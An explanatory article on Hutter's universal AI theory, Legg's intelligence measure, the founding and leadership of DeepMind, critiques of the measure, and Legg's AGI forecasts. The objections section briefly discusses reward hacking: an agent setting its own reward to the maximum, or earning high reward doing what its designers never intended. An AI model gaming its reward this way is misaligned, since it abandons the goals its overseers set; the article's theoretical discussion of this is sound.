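# Universal intelligence and the founding of DeepMind

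## What is universal AI, and who founded DeepMind?

Universal artificial intelligence, or universal AI, is a mathematical theory of an agent that does best on average over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist, developed it around 2000, building on a theory of prediction from the 1960s. Hutter's doctoral student Shane Legg wrote a thesis on it in 2008, and two years later founded the London company DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build a general-purpose AI, one useful for almost anything. The company is now Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models.

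Legg helped develop the theory of universal intelligence and co-founded DeepMind, but the company's work may not be an application of the theory. A theory can inspire a goal without supplying a method for reaching it, and researchers can later use its vocabulary to describe work that had other causes. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of the theory.

### The agent and its environment

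A hotel guest using an unfamiliar shower is an example of an agent interacting with an environment. The guest is the agent, and the environment is everything outside the guest that affects the shower, including the taps, the boiler and a neighbour running a bath. The guest turns a tap (an action), feels the water (an observation) and is more or less comfortable (a reward), then uses that experience to decide how to turn the tap next. The guest wants as much comfort as possible over the whole shower, which may justify a few cold seconds spent finding out which tap does what.

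Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that studies this problem of learning from rewards which actions to take. Its methods typically assume that what happens next depends only on the present situation and action. The shower doesn't quite fit that assumption, because hot water may arrive ten seconds after the guest turns up the heat, and the guest can't feel any sign of it in the meantime. Universal AI doesn't make this assumption, so an environment may respond to everything the agent has done so far.

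The environment can include other players. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) gives the example of chess, where the opponent is part of the environment. Unlike most game theory, the theory does not assume that the opponent plays perfectly. The only firm requirement is that the environment be computable, meaning that a program could simulate it by taking in actions and returning observations and rewards. Anything people have simulated on a computer qualifies, but whether the physical world is computable is an open question.

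The reward is a single number that the theory takes as given. Whoever sets up the problem has to decide where the reward comes from and whether it measures anything worth having.

### Simplicity and prediction

Giving simpler environments more weight requires an exact definition of "simple." The theory uses Kolmogorov complexity, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

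A million-digit string that repeats 01 from start to end can be produced by one line of code that prints "01" half a million times. A string that records a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there is no pattern to exploit and the program has to contain the digits. Exceptions are rare because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

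A sequence can look random and still be simple in this sense. The first million digits of pi look patternless, but a short program can calculate them.

Program length also depends on the programming language, which the theory represents by a universal computer called the reference machine. Changing the machine changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates from one machine's language to the other's. That amount hardly matters for a string of a million digits, but it can change which of two short strings is simpler.

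Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, turned this idea of simplicity into a method of prediction in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction treats every program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, and a program drops out as soon as its output contradicts the data. The total weight behind a string $x$ is

$$M(x)=\sum_{p \text{ prints } x \text{ first}} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

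where $\ell(p)$ is the number of bits of the program $p$ that the machine has read by the time it has printed $x$. To find the probability that the next digit is 1, divide the weight behind $x$ followed by 1 by the weight behind $x$ alone. The weights are less arbitrary than they look. If someone wrote programs by flipping a coin for each bit, $M(x)$ would be the chance that the output began with $x$.

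Suppose the data so far are 010101 and only two programs fit them (the lengths here are invented). A 10-bit program repeats "01" forever, and a 16-bit program prints 010101 and then only ones. The shorter program has $2^6$, or 64, times the weight of the longer, so the predictor gives the next digit about a 98% chance of being 0. If the next digit is 1 instead, the repeating program is ruled out and the predictor expects only ones from then on. The real calculation does this with infinitely many programs.

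The method works for random data as well as fixed patterns. If the data come from a loaded coin, the predictor learns the odds. Solomonoff proved that for any source with computable probabilities, the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities have a finite expected sum, even over an endless sequence. The bound on this sum grows with the complexity of the source, so the predictor can be expected to make a limited number of large errors, and fewer when the source is simple. Legg adds that several standard statistical principles are special cases, including maximum likelihood, which prefers the hypothesis that makes the data most probable.

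Legg even writes that if it were computable, one might consider the problem of induction solved. This strong claim holds only for someone who already accepts that the source of the data is computable and that shorter programs deserve more weight. A philosopher worried about induction may well want an argument for the second assumption.

### AIXI, and why no computer can run it

Solomonoff's predictor only observes, so its forecasts don't affect what happens next. Legg's examples are predicting the movement of the planets and the stock market, at least for an investor with too little money to move prices. The hotel guest's actions, however, do affect the water.

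Hutter combined Solomonoff's predictor with planning to create AIXI, a formal definition of an ideal agent. At each step, AIXI considers every program that could be the environment, discards those that don't fit the history of actions, observations and rewards so far, and gives simpler programs more weight, as Solomonoff did. For each available action, it then calculates the total reward to expect under this weighted mixture, assuming that it also chooses as well as possible at every later step. It takes the action with the highest expected total, receives the next observation and reward, and repeats the calculation. Because later choices in the plan depend on what AIXI will have learned by then, the best action is sometimes one it tries just to see what happens.

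Hutter proved two main results about AIXI's performance. Its behaviour converges to the best possible in any setting where a fully general agent can achieve this. It is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. However, an agent can be Pareto optimal and still do badly in a great many environments. The first result also doesn't guarantee that AIXI converges quickly. Solomonoff's predictor learns fast, but Legg reports that the corresponding result for AIXI is impossible in some settings and an open question in others.

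No computer can run AIXI, mainly because some of the programs it must consider never finish. There are also infinitely many of them, but this matters less because the very long ones carry little weight. If a program has run for an hour and printed nothing, it may print the right digit in the next minute or run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which. Nobody can therefore calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, because one can find a short program for a string but cannot always rule out a shorter one. Solomonoff's weights have the same problem. A computer can add up more and more of the total, but nobody can tell how much is still missing. AIXI needs those weights for every decision, so faster hardware would not make it computable.

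Approximations are possible, with a cap on how long the programs may be and how long they may run, but they still require an enormous amount of computation. Each extra bit of program length doubles the number of candidate programs, and an agent with ten possible actions that looks twenty steps ahead faces $10^{20}$ sequences of actions. In 2008 Legg described the practical methods that people had derived from the theory as "a mere shadow" of it, and wrote that the mainstream of the field had adopted none of them. Until then, the theory had mainly been used to prove things about extremely intelligent machines. AIXI was not widely known among academics, though it had excited a small community interested in general-purpose AI.

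### The founders

Legg belonged to that community before it had a widely used name. He grew up in New Zealand. In the mid-1990s, before AIXI existed, he wrote a master's thesis at the University of Auckland on Solomonoff induction, which AIXI later built on. He then worked as a software developer, including at WebMind, a startup founded by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In the early 2000s Legg and Goertzel popularised the label "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for an AI that can do practically any cognitive task a person can, though the phrase had appeared before.

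Legg did his doctorate under Hutter at IDSIA, an AI research institute near Lugano in Switzerland. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), written during those years, turned informal definitions of human intelligence into a mathematical measure for machines. Legg defended his thesis on 17 June 2008, according to the university's notice, USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). After a fellowship in finance at Lugano, he moved to the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London, which studies the brain with mathematical models. An events listing from that period, Upcoming's *Machine Super Intelligence*, has the outline of a talk he gave. It covers what intelligence is and how to formalise it for machines, then Solomonoff induction, AIXI and a computable approximation called MC-AIXI, and then whether people who want to build an AI can learn anything useful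 from the brain.

Hassabis came to the same question through games and neuroscience. He was born in London in 1976, reached master standard in chess at 13, and at 17 was co-designer and lead programmer of *Theme Park*, a simulation game that sold several million copies. He took a degree in computer science at Cambridge, worked on the AI of another game, *Black & White*, and in 1998 founded his own studio, Elixir, which closed in 2005. He then turned to neuroscience, hoping to find ideas for new AI algorithms in the human brain, and completed a doctorate at University College London in 2009. His best-known finding from that time was that patients with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that memory depends on, also struggled to imagine new experiences. This suggests that remembering and imagining rely on some of the same brain processes.

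Suleyman left Oxford without finishing his degree, helped set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims, and later worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London. He knew Hassabis through family.

### The company since 2010

The three founded DeepMind in November 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014. At the end of 2019, Suleyman announced that he was leaving DeepMind for a policy job at Google. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other leading AI research team. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put Hassabis in charge of the new unit, Google DeepMind. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff they expected the combined talent, backed by Google's computing resources, to speed up progress significantly.

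The leadership changed again on 5 August 2026, when Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. He continues to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as senior vice president. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive, according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

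Legg is still at Google DeepMind, as Chief AGI Scientist. In September 2026 he also became a director and the managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, a new platform for essays on AGI, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. Hutter, his former supervisor, is a senior researcher at Google DeepMind. Suleyman was chief executive of a competitor, Microsoft AI, when Abhijith M B (2026), in *Really, really nervous*, reported on his views in late November 2026.

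## What did Legg's thesis say intelligence is?

Legg begins his thesis by remarking that books on artificial intelligence rarely ask what intelligence is. Most mention the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges can't tell its typed conversation from a person's, and then move on to algorithms. The test didn't suit Legg's purpose because a machine can do better at it by faking typing errors and pretending to be slow at arithmetic, and because he wanted a definition that would also fit dogs, chess computers and machines far more capable than people.

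Legg started by collecting definitions published by psychologists and AI researchers. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) puts the number at 70 or more. Legg based the argument for his own definition, which he developed with Hutter, on ten of them, all about human intelligence. One, from 1937, defines intelligence as an organism's ability to solve new problems. Another, from the psychologist Robert Sternberg, defines it as skill in achieving whatever you want from life in your own social setting.

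Legg and Hutter found that the ten definitions shared a few ideas. Intelligence belongs to an individual dealing with something outside itself. The individual can succeed or fail, so there must be a goal. The definitions also stress learning and adapting, which would be pointless if the individual already knew its surroundings completely. Legg and Hutter combined these ideas into an informal definition, in which an agent's intelligence is its "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

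Legg and Hutter chose the ten definitions because they saw a similar outlook in them, so the agreement is weaker evidence of a consensus than it looks. They also consider definitions that fit less well. A statement signed by 52 experts lists abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter treat these as causes of intelligence, since a machine might achieve its goals by means that people don't have. They reject a 1921 definition based on possessing knowledge, asking whether a library would then be intelligent.

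It is harder to say whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, because the child learns faster but the adult can do more. Legg and Hutter answer that someone who solves a problem at once may only have experience with it, and someone who solves it eventually may only have used patient trial and error. They conclude that intelligence is adapting as quickly as the problem allows.

### From a sentence to a formula

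To turn the sentence into mathematics, Legg and Hutter needed a way to give an agent a goal without explaining it in words. They borrowed one from animal research, where a psychologist can't tell a rat what the task is but can give it food when it does the right thing. A machine receives numbers between 0 and 1 as rewards instead. In a narrow sense, every agent has the same goal, to collect as much reward as it can, but the reward can depend on anything, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

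The next problem is how to compare rewards that arrive at different times. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step. Another spends 80 steps exploring, earning 0.2 per step on average, and then earns 1.0 on every step. After 100 steps the first agent leads by 90 to 36. The second catches up at step 640 and stays ahead after that.

The standard solution is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate. But an agent that discounts by 5% per step hardly looks more than 20 steps ahead, and whatever the rate, some tasks require looking further. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose total reward over all time never exceeds 1. Each environment then has its own balance between early and late rewards, and the measure needs no discount rate.

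Legg and Hutter also had to decide how much each environment should count. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, and they defend this choice with a typical intelligence-test question: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Most people say 10. But the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of $k$, and its fifth value is 58. Test writers mark 10 as correct because they assume that people should prefer the simpler explanation.

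The simpler explanation can be wrong, sometimes disastrously. In another of their examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" You get the note if you answer yes, and he keeps it if you answer no. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player would say yes, but the man will shoot anyone who says yes to that note. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the intelligent answer, so they want a measure that rewards sensible assumptions on average, even if those assumptions sometimes fail.

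The resulting score for an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V(\pi,\mu)$$

where $\mu$ stands for an environment and $E$ is the set of all computable environments that meet the limit on total reward. $V(\pi,\mu)$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so each extra bit in its shortest description halves its weight. The weights add up to no more than 1, which keeps every score between 0 and 1. The "wide range of environments" in the informal definition has become the sum, and the "ability to achieve goals" has become $V$.

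The weights depend only on an environment's complexity, which is different from its difficulty. An intricate environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but trivially easy.

An example with invented numbers shows how the formula works. Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C. A specialist does perfectly in C and badly elsewhere, while a generalist does fairly well in A and B. The table gives their scores on two reference machines.

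| | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | Complexity and weight, first machine | Complexity and weight, second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2 bits, 0.25 | 5 bits, 0.03125 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3 bits, 0.125 | 3 bits, 0.125 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.3 | 5 bits, 0.03125 | 2 bits, 0.25 |
| **Specialist's score** | | | **0.069** | **0.266** |
| **Generalist's score** | | | **0.234** | **0.169** |

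On the first machine, the specialist's score is $0.25\times0.1+0.125\times0.1+0.03125\times1.0$, or about 0.069. The generalist scores 0.234, more than three times as much. On the second machine, C has the shortest program and A the longest. The specialist now scores 0.266 and the generalist 0.169, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed its behaviour.

### How the measure ranks agents

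Nobody can calculate the scores of real agents, but Legg ranks some simple ones by argument. An agent that acts at random scores lowest, except for agents that try to fail. A better agent keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation. It takes that action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. This agent can't cope with an environment that rewards only alternating between "up" and "down", because it doesn't remember its last action. A version that remembers two steps can handle that environment.

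Planning ahead helps too. Legg imagines a playground slide where an agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing, and a large reward for sliding down. An agent that considers only the next reward keeps resting unless a random action takes it up the ladder. An agent that looks two steps ahead climbs, because a climb and a slide together earn about five times as much reward as two rests.

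The ranking is less intuitive for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. It plays chess superbly, but chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in the rest, so its score is tiny. Legg compares it with an agent that can learn only to predict the sequences 0000… and 1111…. Those environments have such short programs that this trivial agent scores higher than Deep Blue.

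Legg admits that intuition suggests the opposite. He replies that such cases arise only with artificial constructions like chess computers, because any person who can play chess can also continue a row of zeros. This is a slightly odd defence of a measure designed for machines. He also accepts that, by this standard, AI research had gone backwards as it moved from simple general systems to powerful specialised ones. He doesn't assume that people would score well either, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the senses, and he thinks some learning algorithms might not be far behind people.

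AIXI has the top score by definition. The formula gives the reward an agent can expect in an environment picked at random, with the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$ as probabilities. AIXI chooses its actions to maximize that expected reward, so no agent can score higher. This assumes that AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine and treat later rewards in the same way. Legg concludes that AIXI's score is an upper limit on the intelligence of all future machines, whatever their hardware.

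AIXI gets the top score on Legg's measure because Legg derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) accordingly calls the score "not surprising". The score is not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent or that the measure is a good one.

Better evidence would come from what AIXI can do in particular kinds of environment, which Legg examines in another chapter of the thesis. He sorts environments into classes and identifies those in which a universal agent learns to behave as well as possible. These include standard prediction problems, repeated choices between slot machines with unknown odds, and ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the present situation contains everything relevant to the future and no mistake is permanent. The guarantee for these decision processes requires an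 agent that looks further and further ahead over time.

Legg and Hutter have kept the idea. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report to which both contributed, describes universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

### Why a strong predictor cannot be simple

AIXI's definition is short, so one might hope that an equally short and elegant algorithm could approximate it on a computer. Legg wondered whether earlier attempts to find one had failed because researchers had missed the right approach or because of a deeper obstacle. He had already studied the question for prediction, the simplest case, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006), which became the basis of a thesis chapter.

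A predictor in this paper is a program that reads the start of a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes. Legg allows it unlimited time, memory and data.

Even so, every predictor fails on some sequence. A program can run the predictor and always print the opposite of its guess, so the predictor gets every digit wrong. That program is the predictor plus a few lines to flip the digit, so the sequence it prints is hardly more complex than the predictor.

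Now suppose that a predictor $p$ can learn every sequence with complexity up to $n$. The sequence that defeats it must have a complexity above $n$. But that sequence is at most a fixed number of bits, $c$, more complex than the predictor. It follows that

$$K(p)>n-c$$

and a predictor that can learn everything up to a million bits of complexity must itself contain about a million bits. Random guessing doesn't get around this. A program can work out which digit the predictor is less likely to guess and print that one, which leaves the predictor doing no better than a coin flip.

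A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences, but not all sequences of that complexity. For example, one that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that begins with a million random digits and continues with zeros forever. Legg also shows that there is a predictor only slightly longer than $n$ bits that can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$, so his lower limit on predictor length is nearly exact.

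The result extends to reinforcement learning, because an agent has to predict the rewards that its actions will bring. Any short, elegant AI algorithm will therefore fail on some problems not much more complex than itself. Legg concludes that elegant and highly general theories that translate into a working algorithm "simply do not exist".

Another theorem limits how much mathematics can help. Suppose someone could prove, for a large $n$, that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity $n$. A short program could then search all possible proofs until it found one like this, and print the predictor. The program would need to contain little more than $n$, which takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down. The predictor would therefore be simple, which contradicts the first theorem. So although strong predictors exist, past a certain strength nobody can prove that a particular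 program is one. Legg estimates that this limit sets in when $n$ is around 1,000 bits. He argues that beyond some point people will have to develop very general algorithms mainly by experiment.

These theorems are limited in scope because the sequences that require a complex predictor are extremely slow to compute. If some program can produce the first $n$ digits of a sequence in fewer than $2^n$ steps, then a single short predictor can learn that sequence and all others like it by trying every program up to a certain length. This search would take far too long in practice. A predictor with a realistic time limit still has the original problem, since it can fail on a sequence that takes slightly longer to compute. But the theorems don't show that such sequences are common in the world.

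It also counts everything a predictor contains when it starts predicting. Training a short learning algorithm on a huge amount of other data beforehand can produce a very complex predictor. The result therefore doesn't rule out a simple algorithm that gets its complexity from data.

The thesis contains one practical method, a way to set the learning rate in temporal difference learning. This reinforcement learning technique adjusts an estimate of future reward after every step, and the learning rate controls the size of the adjustment. Researchers usually have to choose the rate themselves. Legg took a derivation from Hutter's handwritten notes that replaces this choice with an equation, tested it, and extended it to agents that choose actions. The derivation started from statistical principles and did not use AIXI.

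### Objections: a score that nobody can calculate

The formula contains Kolmogorov complexity, so no computer can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, but they can only check for some patterns. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter think it is better to define the ideal and then improve the tests. To test an agent, they suggest running it in a sample of environments and replacing Kolmogorov complexity with something computable, which researchers later tried.

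This is a good reply if the aim is to define intelligence, but it is less helpful for comparing two real systems. Legg could rank his simple agents because each is an obvious improvement on the one before, and he acknowledges that more complex agents are usually hard to rank. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also expresses doubt that anyone will prove interesting general facts about the measure.

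The same paper objects that simple environments count too much. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100, it argues, but those at or below 100 almost completely determine an agent's score. The exact figure depends on the reference machine. Some preference of this kind is unavoidable, because equal weights on infinitely many environments can't add up to 1, but that doesn't justify halving the weight with each additional bit of complexity.

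### Objections: the choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that a suitable choice of machine can make AIXI follow almost any rule of behaviour, however foolish.

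For any computable rule, one can construct an environment that enforces it. The environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the rule, but if the agent ever breaks it, the agent never gets any reward again, an outcome called hell. One can then choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program and so a very large weight. With that machine, AIXI begins almost certain that disobedience leads to hell, and it obeys unless it expects almost no reward from obeying. It never discovers its mistake, because obeying produces the same observations whether or not the threat is real.

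Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each digit it predicts correctly, and the rule gets only every third digit right. AIXI earns a third of the possible reward and could do better by flipping a coin, but it keeps following the rule because it predicts that deviating would earn less. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so AIXI never gets the evidence that would correct this prediction. Solomonoff's predictor sees the next digit whatever it guesses, so a bad reference machine causes only a limited number of extra errors.

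An agent's score depends heavily on the choice of reference machine. An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on another, a result Leike and Hutter titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid". Conversely, any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores almost as high as AIXI on some machine. Leike and Hutter also proved that every agent is Pareto optimal among all computable environments, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards its choices and punishes any others. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other agent.

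Leike and Hutter agree that these reference machines are unnatural, but "natural" is hard to define. Requiring that programs for an ordinary machine need only a short translation to run on the new one doesn't exclude contrived machines. A machine that makes AIXI obey whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward needs a translation of only about ten bits. Translation in the other direction can be short too, if the rule is simple. Someone also has to choose the ordinary machine. An earlier attempt to find a natural machine by averaging over how easily machines simulate one another failed because no stable average exists.

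Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. One modified agent eventually does as well as possible, on average over time, whichever reference machine is used. But it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and it can also meet the standard by entering a trap where every option is equally bad. This remedy also leaves the measure of intelligence unchanged.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though it may still serve as a gold standard. Their examples use deliberately bad machines, so sensible ones may still give similar rankings, as hoped. Nobody has shown that they do, and the ranking in the three-environment example reverses with changes of only three bits.

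### Objections: goals as rewards

Legg and Hutter model reward as coming from the environment, even though the pain of touching a hot stove comes from a person's own body and brain. They point out that an agent in full control of its reward could simply set it to the maximum, which they compare with taking drugs. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. They include this system in the environment only to keep the mathematics simple.

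The reply resolves the problem with the formula, but someone still has to design the goal system. An agent can earn a lot of reward while doing something its designers never wanted, and the measure will still give it a high score because it measures competence rather than good intentions. Legg discusses the dangers separately at the end of the thesis.

Legg and Hutter are also unconcerned with what goes on inside the agent. The philosopher John Searle argued that a system could behave intelligently without understanding anything. They reply that if understanding improves performance somewhere, their measure already includes it, and if it makes no difference to performance anywhere, it is irrelevant to their aim of building powerful and flexible machines.

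### Objections: skill without efficient learning

Chollet argues that a measure of skill can fail to measure intelligence at all, because developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of training data. His example is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It beat top human players, but within days of the public being able to play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks are from the old ones.

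Legg and Hutter had partly anticipated this. An agent that learns slowly loses reward while it is learning, so their measure favours fast learners. It also covers so many environments that gaining skill in one game hardly raises the score. They deliberately leave out computing power, arguing that a rat with human abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

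Their reply doesn't deal with built-in knowledge. Leike and Hutter note that an agent can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's actions for enough of the first steps in a table, then acting arbitrarily after that. The table would be enormous, and nobody could calculate its contents, but an agent that merely looked up its answers would still count as extremely intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block had raised a similar objection to the Turing test. Legg and Hutter respond that they don't care how an agent succeeds, but this matters a great deal to Chollet, who thinks the intelligence lies in the process that produced the table.

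Chollet also rejects the idea of a single scale for all possible minds. He thinks human intelligence is specialised in the same way as physical fitness, which lets a person run, swim and climb, but not survive on Venus. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a small number of points, but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one. He therefore wants to measure AI against human abilities, on tasks that matter to people.

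Critics sometimes support this view with the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats any other when averaged equally over every possible problem. Legg and Hutter correctly answer that their measure doesn't weight all problems equally, but Chollet can still ask why their particular weights matter. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the point with a self-driving car. Nobody would want to be a passenger while universal AI learned to drive, and an agent that starts with knowledge of Earth will do better on Earth than universal AI.

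Chollet's alternative also has problems. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) calls it imprecise and somewhat anthropocentric, and argues that it wrongly assumes a constant rate of learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. Chollet turned his definition into a set of abstract visual puzzles, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure only a talent for that kind of puzzle. Chollet doesn't claim to have found the one true definition. His formal version relies on program lengths on a fixed universal computer, so he too has to choose a reference machine.

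## When did Legg expect human-level AI, and how dangerous did he think it was?

Legg expected roughly human-level AGI in 2025, a prediction he made before he worked with Hutter. Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, told his blog readers that he had expected this for ten years, and he later dated the prediction to 1999. Universal AI describes the most intelligent agent possible but doesn't predict when anyone might build something like it.

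In the post, one of his annual reviews of his own predictions, he replaced the single year with a spread of probabilities. The most likely year was still 2025, but the average was 2028, and he gave a 90% chance of arrival between 2018 and 2036. He explained that he had only worked out his beliefs more carefully, not become more pessimistic, and that the probability he gave to the 2030s pulled the average up. He also predicted that when human-level AI came, sceptics would deny it.

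On 31 December 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind, Legg left his forecast unchanged. He described it as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming nothing as drastic as a nuclear war happened.

### What the 2011 forecast implies

In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. Here the quantity is the number of years until human-level AI, which can't be negative. Its curve rises fairly quickly to a peak, the mode, and then falls slowly, leaving some probability for very long waits. Those long waits make the mean later than the mode.

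Legg gave no percentiles with this forecast and didn't say which year he was counting from, so the figures below are a reconstruction. Suppose the wait begins at the end of 2011, with the mode 14 years away and the mean 17. If the logarithm of the wait has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, then

$$\text{mode}=e^{m-s^2},\qquad \text{mean}=e^{m+s^2/2}$$

Dividing the second by the first gives $17/14=e^{3s^2/2}$, so $s$ is about 0.36. The median wait, $e^m$, is then about 15.9 years. The curve reaches 10% after about 10 years and 90% after about 25, which gives roughly a 10% chance of human-level AI by the start of 2022, 50% by late 2027 and 90% by 2037. Counting to the start rather than the end of 2025 and 2028 makes each date about a year earlier.

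Legg had given his own percentiles six months earlier, in June 2011, when Alexander Kruel asked him for the years by which human-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. Kruel was emailing researchers about the dangers of AI as part of a series for LessWrong, an online forum. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* lists the interviews.

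The interview's middle year matches the reconstruction's, but its range is much wider, with a 10% date about four years earlier than the reconstruction's and a 90% date 13 years later. Both forecasts set aside the possibility of catastrophe, so that doesn't explain the difference. The 2009 post gave yet another range, with only a small chance of arrival after 2036. Over these years, Legg kept roughly the same central date but changed how uncertain he was about it.

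### Computing power and the brain

The oldest part of Legg's argument was about hardware. People had told him in 1990, and again in 2000, that supercomputers couldn't keep getting exponentially faster for another decade, and he enjoyed pointing out that they were wrong both times. In 2009 he extended the trend to $10^{18}$ calculations per second by 2020 and $10^{20}$ before 2030. His 2020 prediction was a little early. Fugaku, the Japanese supercomputer that led the rankings in late 2020, reached less than half of $10^{18}$ on the standard benchmark, and the American supercomputer Frontier became the first in the rankings to pass that figure in 2022.

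In his thesis, Legg used the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. He assumed that the human cortex has about $10^{14}$ connections between neurons, and that neurons can fire about 100 times a second. Multiplying the two gives $10^{16}$ operations per second, ten times what the fastest supercomputer could do in 2008. He called the estimate crude and said nobody would know the real figure until a simulation produced intelligence. But because computing power was growing exponentially, he thought that if the estimate was 100 times too low, the hardware would take only about ten more years to arrive.

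By 2009 Legg had concluded that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle to human-level AI, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. Faster computers would help with that too, because researchers could use them to search for algorithms and to run less efficient ones.

Neuroscience, which he was learning at the Gatsby Unit, also gave him confidence. Experiments suggested that the brain uses a form of temporal difference learning, a technique he had worked on in his thesis. The brain also seemed to switch between planning with a model of the world and relying on learned habits. Legg thought each such discovery narrowed the range of designs an AI designer had to consider. When he asked leading experts whether they would understand reinforcement learning in the brain within ten years, they told him they already had a pretty good idea of how it worked.

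He was less hopeful about the cortex, which handles perception, language and planning. He expected neuroscientists' work on it to be of little use to AGI for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would fill the gap within ten years, with networks that learn layered models of their data. He was broadly right. By 2019, networks trained to predict text had learned a good deal of language, though they used a design he had not named.

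None of these reasons depends on universal AI. In his thesis, Legg listed scaling down AIXI as one route to machine intelligence, alongside simulating the brain and artificial evolution, but wrote that the timing of a theoretical breakthrough is impossible to predict. He also suggested using his measure to select the best agents in artificial evolution, starting with trivial problems and slowly adding harder ones, though he didn't know how well that would work.

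Legg's theory gave him a clear idea of what he was forecasting, but he got the date from elsewhere. Even his argument that machines could surpass people rests on physics and engineering. A brain weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on 25 watts, while a supercomputer of the time could fill a large hall and use 10 million watts. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres per second, about four million times slower than the figure he gives for wires on a chip. He found it hard to believe that nobody could improve on the brain.

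### The forecast of a "proto-AGI"

In December 2011, Legg also made a prediction that was easier to check, that an impressive "proto-AGI" would exist within eight years. He meant a system with basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed. It would also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

No single system did all this by the end of 2019. GPT-2, which OpenAI released that year, handled only text. Its successor, GPT-3, was also limited to text in 2020, although it could pick up some new tasks from a few examples in its instructions. Separate systems had learned to recognise images, transcribe speech or control robots.

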